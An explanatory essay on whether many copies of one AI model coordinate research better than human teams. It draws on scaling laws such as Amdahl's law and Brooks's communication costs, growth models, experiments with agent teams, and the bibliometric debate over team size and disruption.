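# Do many copies of one AI model coordinate better than human teams on research tasks?

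## What it means to coordinate better, and why copies might

A laboratory may spend months hiring ten researchers, who then need more months to learn its instruments and code and get to know each other. They bring different training and different hunches about what to try first. A user can start ten copies of an AI model in a few seconds, and all ten begin with the same knowledge and much the same hunches. Copies are quicker to assemble, but whether they also waste less effort than people when working together is a separate question. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research depend on the answer, since many of them treat automation as a sudden increase in the number of researchers.

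### Copies, agents and harnesses

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and differ only in the text each has received or produced. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and token counts measure how much work someone paid for.

A copy's context is the text it can take into account at a given moment. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens context to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current Claude models. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

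A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a copy of the model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The software that keeps the loop going is called the harness. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), separates the harness from the instructions and tool descriptions around the model, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense suits teams of agents, whose harness also includes the task lists, shared files, message boards and checks.

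Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a feature called *agent teams* for running several copies together. According to its documentation, a lead agent starts the others, gives each an opening instruction and puts tasks on a shared list, from which agents claim work as they become free. Every agent loads the same project files and can message any other by name. But each has its own context, and the lead's conversation history does not carry over. So the copies share what the model learned in training and whatever the project files contain. If the lead has already found that an approach fails, it has to write that down for the others to learn of it.

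### Four meanings of "better"

A team might be better because it finishes sooner, spends less money per result, solves problems that a single worker can't, or loses a smaller share of its output to coordination. Coordination loss is the output a team gives up by dividing work, communicating, waiting, duplicating work and merging results.

One product can do well on some of these and badly on others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an article from a research group that studies AI trends, gives figures for Claude Research, in which several copies look into different parts of a question. Running tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and if that ratio held on the test, each point of score took about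 twice as many tokens.

None of those figures measures the share of effort that the copies lost to coordination. The team scored higher partly because it used more tokens. Giving the team and the single agent the same token budget would remove that advantage, though the single agent might have trouble using all its tokens. Epoch AI points out that putting so many tokens through one context would have required long-context abilities that models then lacked.

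Team efficiency isolates the coordination loss. It is a team's output divided by what its members would produce in total if each worked alone on separate problems:

team efficiency = Y / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Here Y is the output of the whole team and y₁ to yₙ are the outputs of its n members working alone. A value of 1, or 100%, means no loss. A team can exceed 1 if its members supply what others lack. The numbers in this table are invented.

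| | Ten researchers | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Problems one member solves alone in a month | 1 | 3 |
| Problems ten members solve separately | 10 | 30 |
| Problems ten members solve as a team | 7 | 12 |
| Team efficiency | 70% | 40% |

The copies solve 12 problems to the people's 7, but they coordinate much worse. They lose 60% of their potential output, against 30% for the people, and still solve more because each copy is three times as productive as a person. Someone who saw only the monthly totals would wrongly conclude that the copies coordinate better. If next year's model solves six problems a month alone and a team of ten solves 24, output will have doubled, but team efficiency will still be 40%.

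A team running at 40% efficiency can still be worth using, because thirty small results often can't replace one large result needed by a deadline. Low efficiency is still a reason to improve the harness or shrink the team. An efficiency figure also describes a team of only one size. Economists use an exponent, λ, to summarise how the loss changes as a team grows.

### The case for copies

The argument predates current models. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds. A person needs two or even three decades before doing productive work, depending on the work, whereas copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run the copy.

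That saving is mostly in producing workers, and the gain in coordination is narrower. The economist Phil Trammell describes this gain for research teams in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A new copy needs no years of education and no onboarding by colleagues, because it can start with the same weights and context as an existing one. Copies can also pass each other their code, their records of experiments and their results in a form that software can read. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel, but he expects that number to remain finite and builds a growth model around the limit.

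Another claimed advantage of copies is shared purpose. Human organisations spend a good deal on getting people with different interests to work toward the same goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem (passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*). Shulman (2010) had gone further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that for emulations (software reproductions of human brains), competition could favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a leading laboratory and found a competitor.

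Bostrom's definition depends heavily on a common goal, which identical weights do not guarantee. An agent acts on the instructions in its context. If one copy is told to finish a feature today and another to block any code with a security flaw, the two will work against each other as an engineer and an auditor would. Sotala allowed that uploaded human minds, similarly, might co-operate no better than people do now. A laboratory whose staff do not leave to found rivals keeps their valuable knowledge, but it may waste just as much effort internally.

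The most ambitious version is in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which is about future systems that can do basically anything a human can. Patel imagines a firm that copies its best engineers with their tacit knowledge intact, and copies whole teams that have already worked well together. In this firm, a central AI sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Copies exchange internal representations directly instead of text, so miscommunication almost disappears. Patel gave a 25% chance that this roughly describes such firms.

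A developer can already train a model further and distribute the result to every copy, whereas a university can't give all its students the same knowledge by lecturing. But the teams that Anthropic documents communicate through messages, task lists and files rather than by exchanging internal states. A footnote to Patel's essay raises the possibility that firms might prefer such limited communication, because compressing a thought into a message can produce insight.

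### The case against

Copies of a model share gaps in their knowledge. Trammell, who makes much of the case for copies, calls their lack of diversity a severe limitation at present. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as able as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. Trammell suggests that Einstein paired with Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about quantum mechanics, may have advanced the subject faster than a hundred Einsteins could. Agreement from a second copy is worth less than agreement from a second person, and researchers have begun to measure the difference. Trammell does not think the limitation is permanent, because developers can alter artificial networks far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Investment in further training should therefore eventually produce AI teams that are more varied than human ones.

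Sixteen copies of a model can end up doing the work of one. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. At first many separate tests were failing, and each agent worked on a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which amounted to a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Team efficiency during that stage cannot have been much above one sixteenth, or 6%.

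Carlini unblocked the agents by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the kernel's files while the new compiler handled a random remainder, so different agents ran into different bugs. The project produced a working compiler of 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The agents may have got stuck on the same bug partly because they were identical, since they usually picked whatever problem looked most obvious. But sixteen people facing one crash would have met the same bug too. They would probably have talked about it, whereas Carlini's harness let the agents communicate only through files that marked a task as taken.

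The same project complicates the claim that copies need no onboarding. Each of its nearly 2,000 sessions began in a fresh environment with no context, and the agent spent significant time orienting itself, especially as the project grew. Carlini had the agents maintain progress files for their successors. A human recruit goes through one long orientation, while the agents went through a short one every session.

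Limited context also restricts how much copies can share while they work. Suppose ten agents each write 200,000 tokens of code, notes and reasoning in a day. An agent that read everything from the other nine would need room for 1.8 million tokens, but the limit is one million, and context rot would set in well before it reached that limit. The agents therefore have to pass summaries, and someone has to decide what to leave out, which is also a problem in meetings in human organisations.

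Specialisation also reduces the advantage of copies. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objected that copies adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge again, and that the copy with the best average across jobs may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson also thought that most of the coordination gains Shulman expected were easily available by other means. He was writing about emulated brains, but a version of the argument applies to language models. Further training on one subject can weaken a model on others, and copies that have trained separately no longer have the same weights. How much that matters depends on how far the copies diverge. Large training runs already combine updates from thousands of chips working at once, so keeping similar copies synchronised is a familiar engineering problem.

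Researchers also learn through years of practice when to interrupt a colleague, whom to trust and how to hand over half-finished work. According to Epoch AI, agents in August 2025 coordinated mostly by following prompts in which engineers fixed their roles in advance and, in Claude Research, how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such prompts by training models to work together. Anthropic still labels its agent teams experimental and lists faults that human teams also have. Agents sometimes fail to mark a task as finished, which holds up the next one, or the lead starts doing the work itself instead of waiting. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five agents for most work, and it has no commercial reason to understate the useful size of a team because it sells the tokens that agents use.

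### Two comparisons

Testing whether copies coordinate better than people takes four measurements on the same problems: one person, a group of people, one agent and a group of agents. Comparing each group with the single worker of its kind gives that team's efficiency. The human and AI efficiencies can then be compared without deciding how many tokens equal an hour of a scientist's time, because each team is measured against its own members.

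Most studies of agent teams compare a team only with a single agent. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of programming agents, is typical. It gave two tasks either to one agent or to a pair with one task each, and with every model the pair succeeded less often. In trials with larger teams, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These results don't show whether people would have lost less by working in teams, because the benchmark has no human score, only the expectation that human teams should do better or faster than individuals.

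Comparisons of AI with humans often don't measure coordination. Carlini judged that the $20,000 spent on agents was a fraction of what the compiler would have cost him to write alone, let alone with a team. That may well be right, but the agents could have been cheap and capable while coordinating poorly, like the copies in the table.

Trammell says that the question of how far research can run in parallel "has barely been studied". He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. To compare the agents with human teams, groups of human researchers would have to attempt the same problem.

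## Theory: what limits the gain from adding workers

Teams lose efficiency when their members misunderstand each other or do the same work twice. They also lose efficiency because some steps of a task have to wait for earlier ones, no matter who does them. A team of copies could beat a human team only on the first kind of loss. Two models from computing and two from the economics of growth help distinguish the two kinds.

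### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the divisible part of a program. His argument became known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here N is the number of workers, p is the share of the work they can divide among themselves, and 1 − p is the share that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 95 days of the work are divisible. A hundred researchers finish the divisible part in just under a day, but the rest still takes five days, so they are about 17 times as fast as one researcher. A thousand researchers would be 19.6 times as fast, and no number of researchers could be more than 20 times as fast. If only half the work is divisible, the limit is twice as fast.

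Team efficiency is the speed-up divided by N, because N people working alone would finish N such projects in the time one person takes for one. The hundred researchers therefore work at 17% efficiency, even though they lose no time to meetings or duplicated work, because most of them have nothing to do for five days.

The formula assumes that the divisible part splits evenly, that communication is free and that the job has a fixed size. For research, the fixed size is the most doubtful assumption, since a bigger laboratory usually takes on bigger problems. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about computers in 1988. If a hundred researchers work for 100 days, and only five of those days go to steps that one person must do alone, they complete 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 researcher-days, or 95 times what one person would have done. With a serial share of 5%, a team of this size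 therefore falls 83% short of its potential output if it has to finish one project sooner, but only 5% short if it can do more in the same time.

Amdahl's formula also applies to making workers faster instead of adding more of them. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) uses it to calculate that if AI speeds up 40% of the work in scientific progress ninetyfold, the whole gets done only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic because it assumes the proportions of the different bottlenecks are fixed.

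### The cost of keeping in touch

Amdahl's law leaves out communication, the main concern of Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced staff's time, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows much faster than the team. N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand.

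If every pair talks for half an hour a week, each member of a team of ten spends four and a half hours a week talking. In a team of 81, talking takes up all of each member's forty-hour week.

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, combined this cost with Amdahl's law in a formula he called the Universal Scalability Law:

speed-up = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a is the serial share and b is the overhead of keeping one pair of workers consistent. When b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If a is 5% and b is only 0.01%, a hundred workers are 14.4 times as fast as one, but a thousand are only 6.6 times as fast. The best team size in this example is about 97. Beyond that, each additional worker slows the team down, as Brooks warned.

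Few large organisations let every pair talk, though. If everyone reports to a single coordinator, a team of a thousand needs 999 links instead of 499,500. One coordinator can't handle 999 conversations, so organisations add layers. A thousand workers with one manager for every ten people need 111 managers and 1,110 links. Hierarchy also suits the way current agents work. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat another agent as a tool, with a defined input and output. They have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

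A shared board is another way to avoid talking in pairs. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation page describes a feature of its Antigravity programming tool in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a common message board, while a verifier checks their work. Each agent needs only a connection to the board. This saves effort when agents can skip most of the posts, but if all N agents read everything the others post, the number of readings is N(N − 1), which grows as fast as the number of pairs.

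Software can take over some of the reading. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built its own system for recording changes to code because the standard tool, Git, was unworkable with hundreds of agents writing at once. The new system handles around 1,000 saved changes per second at its peak, while an earlier swarm of agents using Git peaked at about 1,000 per hour. Because every change passes through the new system, it can detect collisions without the agents telling each other about each edit.

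Letting every agent see everything could do harm even if reading took no effort. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran swarms of 32 coding agents on a hard optimisation problem and varied only who could see whose programs and scores. When all the agents could see each other, they copied the best program in view, and more than half of them settled on descendants of a single program in about half the time this took in a sparse network. That program had been only slightly better than the others. After the fully visible swarms had stalled, swarms in which each agent saw three or six others gained 5 to 16 times more on a held-out test (one the agents could not practise on). Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of the formulas above includes this harm, because in all of them better information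 can only help.

### Duplicated work

Economists usually model the whole population of researchers at once. In the growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the number of researchers enters with an exponent:

new ideas per year = δ × N^λ × A^φ

N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether existing knowledge makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is the important one for team size. Twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas if λ is 1, but less than twice as many if λ is lower, because some researchers do the same work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

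A hundred researchers achieve as much as ten would without losses if λ is 0.5, and as much as 32 would if λ is 0.75. Team efficiency is N^(λ−1), so with λ at 0.75 it is 32% for a hundred researchers and 18% for a thousand. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that using ten times as many AI agents is worth three to five times as much work by one agent, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

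An invented example shows where such an exponent might come from. There are 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without talking to the others. Ten researchers cover 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred cover 63, and a thousand cover almost all of them. The increase from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies output by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.82. The increase from a hundred to a thousand multiplies it by only 1.6, a λ of 0.2. So λ need not be constant, and a value measured on small teams may be far too high for large ones.

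Communication changes the result. A hundred researchers with a shared list of who has taken what would cover all 100 ideas. If they couldn't talk and all had the same hunch about which idea was best, they would cover only one. Copies of a model can easily share a list, but they are also likely to have the same hunch, so later measurements of how alike they are are important here.

A λ estimated from human science can't simply be applied to copies. The estimate includes the effect of rival laboratories keeping secrets from each other, whereas a developer's agents can all read the same experiment logs. It may also include a fall in quality, if a country that doubles its number of scientists has to hire less able ones, whereas all copies of a model are equally able.

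### A ceiling on useful researchers

In Jones's formula, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a hundred of them or a billion. Trammell finds that implausible. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of a research paper is worth next to nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of designing, building and testing.

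Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that lets researchers work at the same time, such as a simulator accurate enough to replace tests on the production line, or software for running teams of agents:

effective research = the smaller of R and P

R is the amount of research effort available and P is the amount that current tools can absorb. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and could absorb 10,000. Automation then multiplies the researchers by ten every year, while better tools multiply the number the field can absorb by three. These numbers are invented:

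| Year | Researchers available (R) | Researchers the field can absorb (P) | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 270,000 | 270,000 |

From the second year on, adding researchers has no effect, and progress depends on the tools.

The long-run outcome depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps pace with the supply of researchers, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts hold. If P grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

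Trammell writes that neither economists nor AI forecasters had included such a ceiling in their models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) used a model without one to simulate full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A limit on how many researchers can work at once is a different kind of bottleneck, because more automation means reaching it sooner.

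According to Trammell, two things keep P finite in AI research. First, training runs and other experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips would shorten each one. Second, researchers have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine them. Copies might be much better at this, and this is where Trammell expects a one-time jump. If switching from people to copies made P ten times as large in the example above, the ceiling would bind in year four instead of year two. By then the field would be absorbing about eight million researchers, a large gain, but the jump would not change what happens afterwards.

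No one yet knows how high the ceiling is. Trammell's proposed experiment with growing groups of agents would separate the effect of group size from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over time. His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests looking back at a series of past improvements to one small language model. Improvements that work independently of each other could have been found at the same time, while those that work only in combination probably had to come one after another.

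*GitSwarm* (2026) gave agents several research tasks lasting hours, including work on a small language model called NanoChat, and kept their experiments in a shared repository for later agents to use. The paper warns that improvement alone does not show how much the agents gained from earlier agents' discoveries. Finding that out requires tracing which experiments informed which decisions.

### Testing the theory on copies

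Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether rules from computing also hold for teams of copies. A distributed system is a group of computers that each have their own memory and work together by sending messages. Agents are similar. Each has its own context, works at the same time as the others, relies on messages and sometimes fails. But agents write their messages in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous.

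The researchers expected teams to gain most on tasks with few dependencies, within the limits of Amdahl's law. They also expected a trade-off in how work is assigned. Agents that choose their own tasks would send more messages and interfere with each other more often, while teams with a fixed division of labour would have to wait for their slowest member.

Each team had one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). A team had to write 20 short Python functions for mathematics, data analysis or drawing. In the most divisible version, 18 of the functions were independent of each other. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, and in the most serial version 16 did. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up in these three versions to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively.

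In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance. Speed-ups followed the expected order, from the largest on the most divisible tasks to almost none on the most serial ones. Even on the divisible tasks, teams stayed well below Amdahl's limit, with a reported speed-up of 2.19. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude on its own did not fall significantly short. These data support Amdahl's law more clearly as an upper limit than as a forecast, although the abstract by Mieczkowski and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) makes the stronger claim that team scaling follows the classical laws.

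In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and coordination became much more expensive:

| | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the typical self-organising team took longer than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the same function in the first round. Two of them planned different versions of it, one rounding numbers to two decimal places and the other to three.

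The only advantage of self-organisation was a shorter wait, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. It used a lot of tokens, and as self-organising teams grew, they used more without getting faster. Assigning tasks in advance didn't help much with serial work either. Those teams were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Some of those tokens went on replies that achieved nothing. In one run with Gemini, these made up 45% of replies, and many of them congratulated the agent that was still working.

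Teams that chose their own tasks probably did worse than the figures suggest. When a run hit the limit on rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice and excluded it if it still failed. All 91 repeats involved these teams. On the other hand, the functions were tiny (one adds numbers), so messages took up a larger share of the work than they would in a project where each task takes a day. The dependencies were also known in advance, which is rare in research.

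Some of the loss seems to come from the harness. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) let agents track progress on sub-tasks in a shared protocol, reassign work and add new tasks as they discovered them. The agents used fewer tokens, took less time, sent fewer messages and had fewer file conflicts than under several standard designs, including leader-worker hierarchies, and their accuracy was as good or better. Neither study included human teams.

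### When extra agents sit idle

Amdahl's law separates work that can be divided from work that must be done in sequence, but research is usually a mixture of the two that changes as the project goes on. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a research task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only after all the steps it builds on are finished. The graphs are artificial, but Chai fitted them to two real searches from internal experiments, one for a better way to train language models and one for image generators.

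A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The top layer contains a single step, the starting recipe, and every later step is a variant or combination of earlier ones. The layers are widest a little over a quarter of the way down and then narrow again. Steps get longer, from one unit of time at the top to ten at the bottom. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, whenever an agent runs out of steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step.

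These settings are enough to estimate roughly how many agents such a task could use. Ignoring random variation, all the steps together take about 3,000 units of time, and the longest chain, with one step from each layer, takes 93.5. Any number of agents could therefore finish the whole graph at most about 32 times as fast as one agent. The number of steps available at once also changes during the project. With a hundred agents, 99 have nothing to do until the first step is finished, and then about 56 steps become available. In the middle of the project there is enough work for all of them. The bottom three layers contain only about 16 steps in total, so most of the agents would be idle again.

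Those last steps matter because the best recipe lies 94% of the way down a typical graph, and it lay at 94% and 92% in the two real searches. Extra agents can explore more of the wide middle layers and raise the share of steps completed, but they can't skip the chain of steps leading to the best result. They might still help by finding a better chain. Near the top, about five in six variants improve on the step they came from, compared with about one in three at the bottom.

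### Which limits copies could change

The length of the longest chain in Chai's graphs and the serial share in Amdahl's law depend mostly on the task. A ten-day experiment takes ten days whether a person or a copy is waiting for it. The number of possible pairs depends only on the number of workers, so it is also the same for a human team and a group of copies of the same size.

The effort needed to coordinate each pair of workers differs between copies and people. An agent can read a long report in seconds and doesn't need to find a time when a colleague is free, though its limited context restricts how many reports it can take in. Copies also largely avoid the training time Brooks describes, apart from the time they spend getting to know the project. They may duplicate less work than people because they share records, or more because they share hunches. Trammell's ceiling combines all of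 these limits, so copies could raise it, but they can't remove the part that comes from waiting for experiments.

Faster thinking makes it harder to compare copies with people, because a fixed wait then takes up a larger share of the project. Suppose a project needs 80 days of human thinking, which a team can divide, and then a 20-day experiment. One person takes 100 days and ten people take 28, which is a speed-up of 3.6 and a team efficiency of 36%. If copies think ten times as fast, one copy takes 28 days and ten copies take 20.8, a speed-up of only 1.3 and an efficiency of 13%. The copies appear to coordinate far worse than the people, although neither team has lost any time to communication or duplicated work. A fair comparison therefore needs to use tasks where waiting takes up a similar share of the time for one person and for one copy, or to count the waiting separately.

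## Records of human science: team size and output

Judging whether copies of an AI model lose less to coordination than people do requires knowing how much people lose. The largest body of evidence is the published record. Databases list who produced each paper and patent and which earlier work it cites, so researchers can compare teams of different sizes across tens of millions of cases. The databases don't record team efficiency, so researchers have to infer it from counts of papers and citations.

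### Bigger teams and more citations

In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, where research rarely requires a large laboratory, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% over the same period. These figures come from 19.9 million papers. Among 2.1 million US patents, the average number of inventors rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000.

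Papers by teams also receive more citations. In science and engineering, a team's paper received 1.7 times as many citations as a solo author's in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations usually lowers such ratios by only 5% to 10%. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

The advantage looks smaller per person. Papers with two authors received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. If each co-author put as much work into the joint paper as into a solo paper, the two would have received twice the citations of one author by working separately, so team efficiency was 65% in the 1950s and 87% in the 1990s. If they instead split the work of a single paper, the figure for the 1990s would be 174%. The databases don't record hours worked, so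 they can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Output per head

Without data on hours, output can still be compared by dividing each paper equally among its authors and adding up each person's shares. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) uses this method to compare groups of early-career researchers from 1996 to 2015. The average number of papers per researcher rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, or one or two extra papers each. The number of co-authors also rose, and after credit was divided among them, output per researcher rose by only about 8% in chemistry and materials science, fell slightly in the life sciences and showed no clear trend elsewhere.

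The arithmetic is simple, and *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) sets it out for computer science:

papers per author = papers each author appears on / authors per paper

If people appear on two papers a year in teams of four, they produce half a paper each. If they later appear on three papers a year in teams of six, they still produce half a paper each. A count that gives each author full credit for each paper can therefore rise for years without any gain in output per person. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports such a rise across all fields up to 2020.

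Coordination losses may have grown even though the number of papers per researcher stayed flat. Over the same years, researchers gained faster computers and online journals, which should have made each of them more productive, and the losses may have cancelled that gain. Alternatively, papers may have come to contain more work, in which case output per researcher has risen and the count doesn't reflect the increase.

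### Do large teams do a different kind of research?

The best-known finding about team size concerns the kind of work teams produce. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The version that *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million. Both use the disruption index, which is meant to separate work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them:

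disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means that none of the papers citing the paper also cite its references, and −1 means that all of them do.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a hypothetical paper. Of these, 40 cite none of its references and 20 cite at least one. Another 100 papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Its score is (40 − 20) / (40 + 20 + 100) = 0.125, which is mildly disruptive.

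Wu and colleagues found that disruption, measured as a percentile rank, fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to be recognized. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and the rest came from different people doing different kinds of science.

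Team size may not fully explain even the remaining difference. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several large government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to stick to a funded plan, may make small teams behave like large ones.

### The dispute over the index

The disruption index is sensitive to the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose the invented paper had twenty more references. Fifteen of the 40 papers in F cite one of the additions, so they move to B, and R grows to 300 because more papers cite something on the longer list. The score becomes (25 − 35) / (25 + 35 + 300) = −0.03. The paper would now be classed as developing rather than disruptive, although its content and influence have not changed.

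Reference lists have grown, from an average of 7 references per *Nature* article in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that anything else that grew over the same period, including team size, will appear to correlate with falling disruption. They compared standard articles in *PNAS* with the longer, online-only articles that the journal also published from 2011 after the same review process. The longer articles had 39% more references and disruption scores closer to zero, and the references accounted for the entire difference in scores. In 7.8 million papers, after adjusting for references and citations, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The gap between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as noise.

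Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the original study, replied with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the positive result and traced it to counting only citations from a paper's first five years. When they counted ten years or more of citations, the same statistical model gave a negative effect again. This fits the earlier finding that small teams wait longer for recognition.

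Another problem is missing data. A paper with no recorded references scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, and databases often lack the references of old papers. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributed a widely reported fall in disruption since the mid-twentieth century to such entries. *Nature* published this critique in August 2026. According to VUB, the lead author's university in Brussels, correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline.

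Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the fall, disagree. Their *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) counts nearly 100 studies that support their finding, some of which use no citation data. According to a summary by INSEAD, Park's business school, their *Nature* reply reports that the decline persists under the critics' own data and model, and that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are items such as editorials and obituaries rather than research. The dispute concerns change over time, but missing references could also distort comparisons of team size, because old papers tend to have few authors.

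Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much the answer depends on such choices by analysing the same data in 320 ways, varying the definition of the index, the years of citations and the adjustments. Large teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann considered 60 versions best justified, all of which compare each author's papers with that author's other papers. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these, but the effect was tiny. On the average estimate, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, while the gap between a highly disruptive author and a typical one is 30% of a standard deviation.

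In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* reopened the argument over team size. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors', and measured disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the new score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also separates Nobel-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones much more reliably than the old index does.

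Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes nearly all important work look disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, in sodium atoms. The work extended another group's success with rubidium a few months earlier and shared in a Nobel Prize. The old index gives the paper −0.55 and the new one gives it +0.61.

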